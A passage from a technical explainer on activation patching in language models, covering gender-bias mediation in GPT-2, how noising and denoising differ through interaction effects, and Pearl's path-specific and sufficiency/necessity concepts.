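| GPT-2 small | 117M | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1,558M | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

On Winobias, the effect mostly grows with model size. In the largest model, changing "she" to "he" roughly doubles the ratio. Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its biases. The professions column fits this explanation less well because the effect shows no upward trend across the four smaller trained models and is noticeably larger only in the largest.

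The model with random weights is untrained, and its effects are small on all three datasets, so training must produce most of the bias. The trained models' effects are far larger than the random model's on the professions dataset, but the gap is much smaller for the smallest trained model on the other two. Dropping examples with negative effects may also be why the random model's average effect is above zero on those two datasets.

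Jobs stereotyped as female account for most of the professions average. In GPT-2 small, their mean total effect is 129, compared with 15 for jobs stereotyped as male. The study attributes this difference to stronger stereotypes about the female-stereotyped jobs on its list. The proportional measure would amplify any such difference, because a stronger stereotype makes the denominator smaller. Across professions, the logarithm of the total effect correlated with people's ratings of how gendered each job is, with coefficients of 0.35 to 0.45 depending on the model.

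### How few components match the full effect

Vig and colleagues next asked how many mediators must be patched to match the effect of patching all of them. They built sets of heads in two ways. The top-k method ranks heads by their individual indirect effects and takes the k highest. The greedy method adds, at each step, the head that most increases the indirect effect of the set.

In GPT-2 small on Winobias, ten heads were enough to match the joint effect of all 144. The first six heads the greedy method picked were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. Across the four smaller versions of GPT-2, the share of heads needed was 6% to 8% on Winobias and 4% to 5% on Winogender. The random model had no comparable concentration.

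The three heads with the largest individual effects attend to different parts of the nurse and farmer example. Head 10 in layer 5 attends to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, head 8 in layer 5 attends to the words just after that candidate, and head 6 in layer 4 attends to the other candidate.

Many of the remaining 134 heads reduce the effect when patched, so the joint effect of all 144 is a net figure. A set that leaves out these opposing heads can reach the same figure with fewer heads.

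In GPT-2 small, patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching them all, and 57% of those neurons were in the word embedding or the first layer. Part of this pattern follows from the experiment's design. Patching the profession's whole embedding amounts to editing the word, so it produces the total effect. A patch at a deeper layer cannot remove the information about "nurse" that later words have already received from the layers below. Early neurons would therefore have an advantage in this experiment regardless of where the model mainly processed gender.

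The effect is also concentrated in a few heads in some newer models, but not in others. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, also patched attention weights and used the same kind of ratio. In GPT-2 small on Winobias, the best 10% of heads found by the greedy method had an effect of 0.111, and the best 40% had an effect of only 0.120. For larger models they used a faster search based on gradients. The effect in Qwen3-1.7B also rose only slightly, from 0.090 to 0.097, but in Llama-3.2-1B it rose from 0.75 with 10% of the heads to 2.75 with 40%.

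### Other architectures

The 2020 study repeated the attention experiments on Transformer-XL and XLNet, which, like GPT-2, predict text one token at a time. A few attention heads again accounted for most of the effect.

Results were less consistent for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which are masked language models trained to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides. These models do not directly give the probability of a continuation such as "was caring". There are several reasonable ways to construct one, and Vig and colleagues tried six. For the large version of BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method and spread out under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. Vig and colleagues suspect that the disagreement with GPT-2 comes more from the scoring than from any difference in how the models work.

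They also report that larger versions of a model generally had larger total effects, but their figures include clear exceptions. On the profession sentences, for example, the total effect was 29.6 for the base version of RoBERTa and 1.8 for the large one. In the neuron results, none of the five other models had GPT-2's sharp drop in effect after the embedding layer.

### Why the direct and indirect effects nearly add up

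On Winobias, the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect. This held for each of the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small, and for all heads patched together in the different versions of GPT-2. Vig and colleagues found this surprising because the effects need not sum this way in a nonlinear network.

They trace it to a condition that appears in the study as Equation 11:

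Y(edited) − Y(edited, M(original)) = Y(original, M(edited)) − Y(original)

If the edited sentence is labelled clean, the left side of Equation 11 is M's total indirect effect and the right side is its pure indirect effect. They differ by the interaction, so the equation holds only if the interaction is zero. The total effect is then the sum of the pure direct and pure indirect effects. The study's measures are these three effects divided by Y(original) and averaged over sentences, so its total effect is also the sum of its direct and indirect effects.

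The invented mediator from the nurse example does not meet the condition. The condition's left side is 13.1 − 12.6 = 0.5, and its right side is 0.28 − 0.14 = 0.14. The direct and indirect effects sum to 89 + 1 = 90, which is 2.6 less than the total effect of 92.6. This shortfall is the interaction, 0.5 − 0.14 = 0.36, divided by the original output of 0.14.

To test the condition, Vig and colleagues computed both sides for every head on every Winobias example, again dividing by the original output. A line fitted to the points had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two sides agree well on average, but the R² of 0.78 leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained. Some heads must therefore interact with the rest of the model on particular sentences, even if the interactions largely cancel on average.

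The strongest evidence for additivity comes from the heads with large effects. Most heads barely affect the output, so both sides of Equation 11 are close to zero for them and the equation holds automatically. In the neuron design, additivity for all neurons together is true by definition, so it is not evidence about the network.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the result on Winobias to the edit, because changing "she" to "he" shifts the model's activations only slightly, which limits any interaction.

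They also found much less agreement on a task that they label "Gender Bias" and credit to the 2020 study. They ranked every attention head in GPT-2 small by its average pure indirect effect, and again by its average total indirect effect. The rank correlation was 0.603, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The direction of patching could therefore noticeably change which heads appear most important.

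This need not contradict the additive result, because the two experiments probably used different sentences. Vaidvanathan and colleagues do not specify which of the 2020 datasets produced the 0.603, and their appendices describe only the IOI task and a task about completing years. The profession sentences seem more likely, because the prompts for the year task came from Hanna and colleagues, who use the profession sentences for their own gender-bias task. Replacing "nurse" with "man" is also a bigger change than replacing "she" with "he". The mediators differ too, since the newer experiment patches each head's output and the older one patched only its attention weights.

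### What the binary design leaves out

Both designs compare a masculine option with a feminine one, because the datasets do. Vig and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also ran further experiments with the singular "they", in which the edit replaces the profession with "person" and the output is the probability of "they".

The total effects were much smaller and more uniform, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four versions of GPT-2 up to large. One reason is that "they" was unlikely after every profession. In the distilled model, its probability after "The ___ said that" ranged from 0.2% to 4.2%, while that of "he" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%. In GPT-2 medium, the indirect effects were also spread much more evenly over the layers. According to the study, this suggests that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The evidence is hard to interpret,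 though, because "they" can also be plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" may well refer to the accountant's clients.

The study is also limited to models that are small by current standards and had not gone through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. That training could change how strong the bias is and which components produce it.

### Later work on the same task

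Hanna and colleagues used the 2020 code to generate 986 sentences about professions, balanced between jobs stereotyped as male and as female. They replaced the ratio of probabilities with a logit difference. They scored the 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, whereas the earlier study counted heads and neurons. Circuits with at most 2,000 of these connections preserved more than 80% of the bias when the other connections carried corrupted activations. This agrees with the original finding that a small part of the network is enough.

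It is less clear where that part lies. According to *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a 2023 study by Chintam and colleagues masked heads in GPT-2 and found that those responsible for gender bias were mostly in the last four layers. The 2020 study found them in the middle layers. Both results may be right, since the middle heads help determine whom a pronoun refers to, whereas the 2023 study used the profession task, in which the model has to produce the pronoun.

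Other researchers have applied the approach to larger models. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses Winobias templates to find circuits in Llama-3-8B, keeping only sentences where bias leads the model to the wrong answer. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces activations layer by layer in models that take both images and text.

The most serious concern about the nurse example is that it may not isolate bias. The edit swaps a word with a stereotyped gender for one with a factual gender, and a component could respond to either kind of gender. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared the two kinds in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, using prompts about people such as nurses and prompts about people such as women and sisters. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, one circuit found on stereotyped prompts fully reproduced the model's performance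 on a factual task.

They then selected the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped predictions and set them to zero. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, which on its own would look like successful debiasing. But the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91% to 80%. The neurons found with a nurse-to-man edit may likewise handle gender in general, not just the stereotype.

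## Why patching in the two directions gives different numbers

Denoising and noising exchange the same two activations of the same component, but in the gender-bias experiments their results were only sometimes close. The difference between them is the interaction, which is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute it to the design of the transformer. Each component adds its output to a residual stream that already carries other information about the prompt, and later layers respond to the sum.

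### What a patch changes in the residual stream

In symbols, a layer that receives the stream x first adds the outputs of its n heads:

z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

It then adds the output of the MLP:

next x = z + MLP(z)

If the mediator M is a head, the stream z at the point where M writes is the sum of M's output, the incoming stream and the outputs of the other heads in the layer. The bypass contributes everything in this sum except M's output. If M is the MLP, the bypass contributes z itself. In models such as Pythia, where attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same input, a head's bypass also includes the output of the MLP in its layer.

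A patch replaces M's output and leaves the bypass contribution unchanged. In a denoised run, the later layers receive M's clean output added to a corrupted remainder, while in a noised run they receive M's corrupted output added to a clean remainder. M's measured effect can depend on the remainder because several operations in the later layers combine the two parts of the sum instead of responding to each separately. Layer normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its spread, so the same head output has less influence in a stream with larger values. An MLP neuron may barely respond to an input until other inputs have pushed it past a threshold. Attention multiplies one part of the stream by another.

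Attention gives a simple worked example. A head decides how much to attend from one position to another by multiplying a query, computed at the first position, with a key, computed at the second. Queries and keys are vectors, but suppose here that each is a single number, equal to 1 on the corrupted prompt. M's clean output raises the query by m, and the clean content of the bypass raises the key by b. The attention score is then

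(1 + m)(1 + b) = 1 + m + b + mb

Leaving out the constant 1 gives Y = m + b + mb. Let m and b both be 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt.

| Run | m | b | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The pure indirect effect is 1 − 0 = 1 and the total indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2. The difference comes from the product mb. Denoising leaves the product at 0 because b stays at 0. Noising sets both m and the product to 0, so the total indirect effect includes the product's contribution.

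If the product has a minus sign, so that Y = m + b − mb, the clean output is 1 and the denoised and noised outputs are still 1. The pure indirect effect is again 1, but the total indirect effect is now 0 and the interaction is −1. Because m and b are substitutes, removing either one from the clean run leaves the output unchanged. This is the simplest case of a general pattern that *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes, in which each direction of patching misses a kind of logical gate that the other recovers.

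### Effects along chosen paths

An indirect effect through M should include the routes that pass through M and no others. Pearl made this idea precise in 2001 with the path-specific effect. In a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences, we choose which arrows may transmit a change in the treatment. Each variable then receives the values that result from the change along the chosen arrows, and the values from the reference condition along all the others. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

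Pearl called this deactivating a path, which differs from holding a variable constant. In his example, X influences Z, Z influences W, and W influences Y, but X also influences W directly and Z also influences Y directly. Measuring only the effect along X → Z → W → Y requires computing W from the new value of Z and the old value of X, and Y from the new value of W and the old value of Z. Holding Z or W constant would not work, because both have to change.

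Proposition 3.1 of Vaidyanathan and colleagues identifies which paths a patched run includes. Write Φ(r, h) for the network's output when the bypass contributes r and M contributes h, and write r′ and h′ for the corrupted values. The four runs are:

| Run | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean | Φ(r, h) |
| Denoised | Φ(r′, h) |
| Noised | Φ(r, h′) |
| Corrupted | Φ(r′, h′) |

We find the path-specific effect through M by deactivating the bypass arrows, so that they carry r′ even though the prompt is now clean. M still receives clean input and produces h. The later layers start from r′ and h, and every route from there to the output stays active, including those through later heads and MLPs. The output is Φ(r′, h), the same as in the denoised run. Subtracting Φ(r′, h′) gives the pure indirect effect.

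Noising gives Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′), the total indirect effect, which equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The pure direct effect is also path-specific. Deactivating only the arrow from M into the stream gives the output of the noised run, Φ(r, h′), and subtracting the corrupted output from it gives the effect through the bypass. The interaction belongs to neither set of paths because it appears only when clean information travels along both.

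Whether denoising or noising isolates the paths through M depends on which prompt is the reference, so neither is the correct direction in general. The proposition takes the corrupted prompt as the reference, which is why denoising isolates those paths there. If the clean prompt is the reference instead, the two directions swap roles and noising isolates them.

### The recanting witness

Pearl observed that path-specific effects are much harder to estimate from data than natural direct and indirect effects, and left open which path-specific effects can be estimated this way. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered that question four years later in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*.

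Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. A researcher who suspects that AZT and antibiotics are harmful in combination might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT.

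The answer requires pneumonia to have two values at once: the value it has with AZT where it affects survival directly, and the value it would have without AZT where it affects survival through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their testimony. The same question about painkillers doesn't have this problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only the value they would have without AZT.

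A path-specific effect has a recanting witness if the treatment reaches some intermediate variable by an active path, and that variable reaches the outcome both by an active path and by a deactivated one. Avin and colleagues prove that no set of experiments can determine such an effect, even if researchers can randomise every variable. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates this condition in terms of single arrows. The arrow from AZT to pneumonia can carry "treated" or "untreated", but experiments cannot determine an effect that requires it to carry both.

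The proof uses two artificial populations that no experiment can distinguish. In terms of pneumonia, two thirds of patients in each population stay free of it without AZT and one third do with AZT. In one population, AZT gives pneumonia to two thirds of patients and prevents it in the rest. In the other, AZT gives pneumonia to one third and has no effect on the rest. Trials produce the same rates in both populations, but the AZT question can have different answers, because the answer depends on how each patient's state with AZT pairs with that patient's state without it.

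Almost every patching experiment has a recanting witness. When a researcher denoises one head, the stream entering that head's layer influences the output with its clean value through the head and with its corrupted value through the bypass. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes a closely matching problem in medicine. It lists five hypothetical outcomes for a treatment that acts through an intermediate variable and a mediator. Standard assumptions are enough to estimate all but one, in which the treatment and the intermediate variable take their values from one condition and the mediator takes its value from the other. If the treatment is the prompt, the intermediate variable is the stream before the head, and the mediator is the head, this outcome is the output of a patched run.

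The recanting witness does not prevent estimation here, because a researcher can run the network on both prompts, but it explains what is unusual about the patched state. The later layers receive two incompatible results of the same earlier computation, one from each prompt, and their response to this mixture affects both indirect effects.

### Interaction as curvature

Proposition 3.2 gives a formula for the interaction. Let δ_M be M's clean output minus its corrupted output, and let δ_B be the same difference for the bypass. Let Ψ be everything the network computes from the point where M writes up to the output measure, as a function of the stream z. If the stream at that point has the value z′ on the corrupted prompt, its values in the four runs are:

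- corrupted: z′
- denoised: z′ + δ_M
- noised: z′ + δ_B
- clean: z′ + δ_M + δ_B

These are the corners of a parallelogram. To describe the points between them, define

g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + s δ_M + t δ_B)

where s and t run from 0 to 1. Here s is the fraction of M's change that has taken place, and t is the fraction of the bypass's change. The derivation then takes five steps.

1. The total indirect effect is g(1, 1) − g(0, 1), and the pure indirect effect is g(1, 0) − g(0, 0). Both move s from 0 to 1, with t at 1 for noising and at 0 for denoising. The interaction is the difference between them.

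2. The change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 is the integral of its slope in s. The interaction is therefore

   ∫₀¹ [∂g/∂s (s, 1) − ∂g/∂s (s, 0)] ds

3. The bracket is itself a change, this time in the slope as t goes from 0 to 1. Writing it as an integral over t gives

   interaction = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂t∂s dt ds

4. By the chain rule, the second derivative at each point equals δ_Mᵀ H(z) δ_B. H is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the slope in one direction changes as the stream moves in another.

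5. δ_M and δ_B are the same at every point, so they come out of the integral:

   interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram. In the example Y = m + b + mb, m and b each change by 1. The slope with respect to m is 1 + b, which is 1 when b is corrupted and 2 when b is clean. Because m changes by 1, these slopes equal the pure and total indirect effects, respectively. The second derivative in m and b is 1 everywhere, so the formula gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

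The derivation requires Ψ to have continuous second derivatives. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the usual parts of a transformer meet this requirement, including softmax, layer normalisation and the smooth activations GeLU and SiLU. A network with ReLU activations does not meet it everywhere, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero.

The formula also implies that the interaction is at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. If the curvature is roughly constant, halving both δ_M and δ_B cuts the interaction to about a quarter, but M's effect only to about a half. The indirect effects in the two directions therefore tend to nearly agree when the edit to the prompt is slight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this reasoning to explain the near-additive results on Winobias.

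The interaction is exactly zero if M's output is the same on both prompts, if the bypass contribution is the same on both prompts, or if the later layers respond additively to the two changes. This is true even for networks with sharp corners. An additive response can be curved, as long as the effect of changing M's output doesn't depend on the bypass contribution. For example, Y = m² + b² is curved in both variables, but a given change in m has the same effect on Y whatever b is, so denoising and noising give the same number.

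If the bypass has the same value on both prompts, the interaction is zero even when M's effect depends heavily on the bypass. For example, if Y = m + b + mb and b is 2 on both prompts, then Y = 2 + 3m and both indirect effects are 3, but M's effect would be only 1 if b were 0. A small interaction is therefore evidence about one network on one pair of prompts, and does not establish that M works the same way in other contexts.

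### How far the two effects diverge in trained models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the two rankings of attention heads on tasks other than gender bias. On subject-verb agreement, where a model has to choose between forms such as "is" and "are", the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996, so a researcher would pick almost the same heads whichever way they patched.

On the Greater-Than task, the correlation between the two directions in GPT-2 small was 0.513, lower than the 0.603 for gender bias. A Greater-Than prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should prefer two-digit endings above 32. The corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01, which makes nearly every ending acceptable. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the correlation on this task fell to 0.10, so a head's rank in one direction barely predicts its rank in the other.

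These correlations measure interaction only indirectly. If every head's total indirect effect were twice its pure indirect effect, the interactions would be large but the rankings would be identical. A low correlation can also overstate the practical disagreement. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and if most of them barely affect the answer, tiny interactions can reorder them without changing which few rank at the top. The correlation of 0.10 shows that the full ranking of heads depends on the patching direction, but a researcher who wants only the ten most important heads would need to compare the top ten from each direction.

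The error in attribution patching, a faster substitute for patching, is separate evidence that the later layers are curved. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by the slope of the output, so a researcher can score every component without running a separate patch for each. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the largest part of the error is usually ½ δ_Mᵀ H δ_M. For a component that writes into the residual stream, H is the same Hessian as in the interaction formula, but here M's change appears on both sides of H, while the interaction formula has the bypass's change on one side.

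In GPT-2, the average error for the five most important components was 18% of the range of true effects on the IOI task and 44% on Greater-Than. Correcting for curvature in five small steps reduced these errors to 3% and 23%. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole downstream network with that of the neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The curvature therefore comes mostly from how later layers process an activation, as Proposition 3.2 assumes. They corrupt Greater-Than prompts with a random token and measure a log-probability, so the 44% cannot be compared directly with the correlation of 0.513. Curvature along M's own change also doesn't guarantee an interaction with the bypass. For example, Y = m² + b² is curved in m but has no interaction between m and b.

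The two patching directions can agree even when the network is nonlinear and the effects are large. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, which estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from brightness measurements and an image. They corrupted the input by swapping in a different galaxy's image, then patched the contribution of one block of layers at a time. They measured the output with R², the share of variation in redshift that the predictions explain.

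| Run | R² |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.93 |
| Corrupted | −0.13 |
| Denoised, first block | 0.93 |
| Noised, first block | −0.11 |

The pure indirect effect is 1.06 and the total indirect effect is 1.04, so the interaction is only −0.02. It is small because the first block carries nearly the whole effect. The block's bypass changes because the corrupted run contains the wrong image, and the later blocks are nonlinear, but the change in the bypass makes almost no difference to the predictions in either setting. None of the other 11 blocks was both sufficient and necessary by these tests.

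Experiments that restore a component and experiments that remove one sometimes disagree for a different reason. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares patching with ablating a component by editing the weights. Patching changes an activation by the difference between its values on two prompts, while ablation removes its entire value on one prompt. The two can give different results even in a purely additive model, because they change the component by different amounts. To measure the interaction, a researcher has to noise and denoise with the same pair of activations.

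### Compiled programs as a test case

Interpretability researchers rarely know the right answer when they test a method on a trained model. They can avoid this problem by using Tracr, a compiler that converts short human-written programs into transformer weights. The program specifies what each component does, so researchers can check whether a method finds the components that matter.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 compiled programs and found them near zero throughout 99 of them. This is probably partly because Tracr stores different program variables along separate directions in the residual stream. It also leaves out layer normalisation, so one component's output does not rescale another's. Interactions then arise mainly where a later step of the program combines two variables that both differ between the prompts.

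On those 99 programs, the pure and total indirect effects are nearly equal, so a benchmark built from them cannot show which one a method estimates. It also cannot test whether a method handles components whose importance depends on the rest of the network. A method could score perfectly and still rank heads misleadingly on Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. Compiled programs are still useful for catching methods that fail even in simple conditions. To test interaction, benchmark designers could report results on the other 30 programs separately, or write new programs that combine variables more often.

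### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Denoising with the corrupted prompt as the reference measures the pure indirect effect, which excludes the interaction by definition. A researcher who wants to assign each component its own share of the credit might see the interaction as an error and always patch in this direction. But this misses components that contribute only when the rest of the network has clean input. In the IOI circuit, several heads that help detect the repeated name have pure indirect effects close to zero for this reason.

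Choosing more similar prompts shrinks δ_M and δ_B, and the interaction shrinks with them. But it may also remove the difference that a mechanism responds to, so that patching no longer detects the mechanism in either direction.

A third option is to patch interacting components together as one mediator. This larger mediator can still interact with its bypass. The researcher also has to find the right group first, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for all interactions, and that such a search is infeasible for current models.

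They argue instead for treating the interaction as a result in its own right, as epidemiologists do when they study how two causes of a disease combine. A large interaction indicates that a component's importance depends on the prompt. When the bypass is clean, M contributes more if the interaction is positive and less if it is negative. For instance, the IOI head with the largest pure indirect effect ranks only 12th by total indirect effect, because a negative interaction cancels most of its contribution.

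This is a good reason to publish both effects, since the second takes only one more run per component. Interpreting the interaction is harder. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs in the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do, partly by disabling groups of them. They caution that where a function is spread over many components, an interaction may mix several contributions and have no clear meaning.

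One number also has to summarise M's relationship with everything in the bypass. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of reading a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Their main example is a function of three inputs that equals 1 when an odd number of them are 1. They prove that some standard scores for pairs of inputs are zero on this function, while others misrepresent the three-way dependence as pairwise values of ±¼.

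The same function shows that the interaction between a mediator and its bypass can be zero even when the mediator's effect depends on the bypass. Let M be one input, let the bypass be the other two, and let all three change from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean prompt. The corrupted output is 0, the denoised output is 1, the noised output is 0 and the clean output is 1, so both indirect effects are 1 and the interaction is zero. This happens because changing either bypass input reverses M's effect, and changing both restores it. If only one bypass input had changed, switching M from 0 to 1 would have lowered the output.

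Backup components raise a similar problem. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove the component that the backup would replace and then measure the backup's effect again.

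## Reading a patching effect as sufficiency or necessity

Researchers often report a patching effect, which is a number, as a claim about what a behaviour requires. Heimersheim and Nanda read denoising as a test of whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it, but note that neither result generally implies the other. This reading is now common enough to appear in software documentation. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In the library's documentation, noising "measures necessity" and denoising "measures sufficiency".

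The four forward passes let us define both claims precisely. A mediator M is fully sufficient if the denoised output equals the clean output, so that the pure indirect effect equals the total effect. M is fully necessary if the noised output equals the corrupted output, so that the total indirect effect equals the total effect. A component can fall well short of both standards and still matter. In the earlier example, where the total effect is 4.0, denoising M recovers 1.5 and noising it removes 2.0. Someone who calls such a component "necessary" probably means only that noising it does noticeable damage, which is a much weaker claim than full necessity.

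### Pearl's two fractions

Pearl also used "sufficient" and "necessary" in 2014, but to describe shares of the total effect. The fraction NIE/TE, the natural indirect effect over the total effect, is the share that mediation is sufficient to produce. The fraction 1 − NDE/TE, where NDE is the natural direct effect, is the share for which mediation is necessary. With the corrupted prompt as the reference, the first fraction is the pure indirect effect over the total effect, so denoising measures it. The second is the total indirect effect over the total effect, so noising measures it.

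His example is a training programme that helps students pass an exam, partly by getting them to do more homework. Without the programme, 40% of students do more than three hours of homework a week, and with it 75% do. Among untrained students, 30% of those who do this much homework pass, against 20% of the others. Among trained students, the figures are 80% and 40%. These numbers determine all four combinations:

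| Programme | Homework habits | Pass rate | Corresponding run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | as without the programme | 24% | corrupted |
| No | as with the programme | 27.5% | denoised |
| Yes | as without the programme | 56% | noised |
| Yes | as with the programme | 70% | clean |

The programme raises the pass rate by 46 percentage points. The extra homework alone would raise it by 3.5 points, or 7.6% of the total effect (Pearl gives 7%). If students took the programme but kept their old homework habits, the pass rate would be 14 points lower than with the full programme, a drop equal to 30.4% of the total effect. The difference between the 14 points and the 3.5 points, 10.5 points, is the interaction.

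The fractions are relevant to different policy questions. Homework achieves little without the training, so the 7.6% is evidence against the claim that the programme works only by encouraging homework, which a school could do more cheaply. The 30.4% is relevant to a school that already runs the programme and is thinking of cutting homework.

The two fractions are equal if there is no interaction. Either can be negative, and both become unstable when the total effect is close to zero.

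### AND, OR and additive gates

Logic gates are the simplest cases in which a component can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B that feed into a component C, where only C connects to the output. Let A and B both be 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt, and let A be the mediator.

| C computes | Corrupted | A denoised | A noised | Clean | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Interaction |
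|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A is fully necessary in an AND gate, but it can't produce any of the effect by itself. In an OR gate, A is fully sufficient, though the network can produce the full effect without it. In a sum, A contributes half the effect, so both of Pearl's fractions are one half and A is neither fully sufficient nor fully necessary.

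A sweep that noises one component at a time therefore finds A, B and C if the gate is an AND, but only C if it is an OR. A denoising sweep does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND gates where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where heads do the same job in parallel. But the dependence between heads creates an AND gate only if the later head also depends on some other clean input. Otherwise, denoising the earlier head restores both.

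Whether we describe a component as an AND or an OR gate also depends on whether we ask what produces the behaviour or what breaks it. Corrupting either input of an AND gate stops it working, so someone studying how the behaviour breaks would call the same component an OR. A's clean value is necessary for the behaviour exactly when its corrupted value is sufficient to break it. Necessity and sufficiency swap in the same way when the reference prompt changes.

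### The Nobel Peace Prize circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda work through an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two embeddings and raises the logit for "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

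Noising the head, the neuron or either embedding breaks the behaviour, so all four are necessary. Denoising restores the behaviour only at the neuron. The head's output and the "Peace" embedding form an AND gate. Denoising only the head brings "Nobel" to a position that still holds a random word, and denoising only the "Peace" embedding leaves the head copying a random word there.

The neuron is sufficient because its stored value comes from the clean run, where both embeddings and the head were clean. Patching it restores all the upstream effects that reach the output through it, even though the upstream components stay corrupted. A late component can therefore look sufficient even if it computes little of the answer itself. In the extreme case, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer is always fully sufficient and fully necessary for the next-token prediction, because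 the logits depend only on it, but patching it shows nothing about how the network found the answer.

A set of components that restores the behaviour may also be only part of the circuit. Suppose the output needs two chains, A → B → C and D → E → F. Denoising B and E together is enough, because C and F then compute their clean values and the corrupted values of A and D no longer matter. But if the researcher starts from the clean run and noises everything they believe to be irrelevant, they have to leave all six components unpatched to preserve the behaviour. The same is true of the Nobel circuit when the researcher patches individual connections. Denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the behaviour, but when noising, the researcher must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron unpatched.

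If the corrupted prompt keeps the word "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", the neuron's "Peace" input is already clean. Denoising the head then supplies the missing "Nobel" input, and the model predicts "Prize" again. The head has gone from insufficient to fully sufficient, although the network and the head's clean activation are unchanged. A denoising result therefore shows that an activation is sufficient given what the corrupted run still provides, but not that the component could produce the behaviour in any other context.

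### Redundant causes

Noising gives a misleading result when a network has more than one way to reach the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event E depends on an event C if E would happen with C and would not happen without it. Both events have already happened in the clean run, so only the second condition needs testing, and noising tests it. Lewis later noted that this kind of dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so a noising effect of zero is weak evidence that a component plays no causal role.

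One way this can happen is overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each is enough to produce the effect. If two power lines supply a hospital ward, cutting either one leaves the lights on, so someone who tests the lines by cutting one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Mueller argues that interpretability methods systematically miss causes of this kind.

In preemption, one cause produces the effect and prevents another from doing so. Suppose a hospital ward runs on mains power and has a generator that starts only when the mains fail. Cutting the mains leaves the lights on, although the mains had been powering them.

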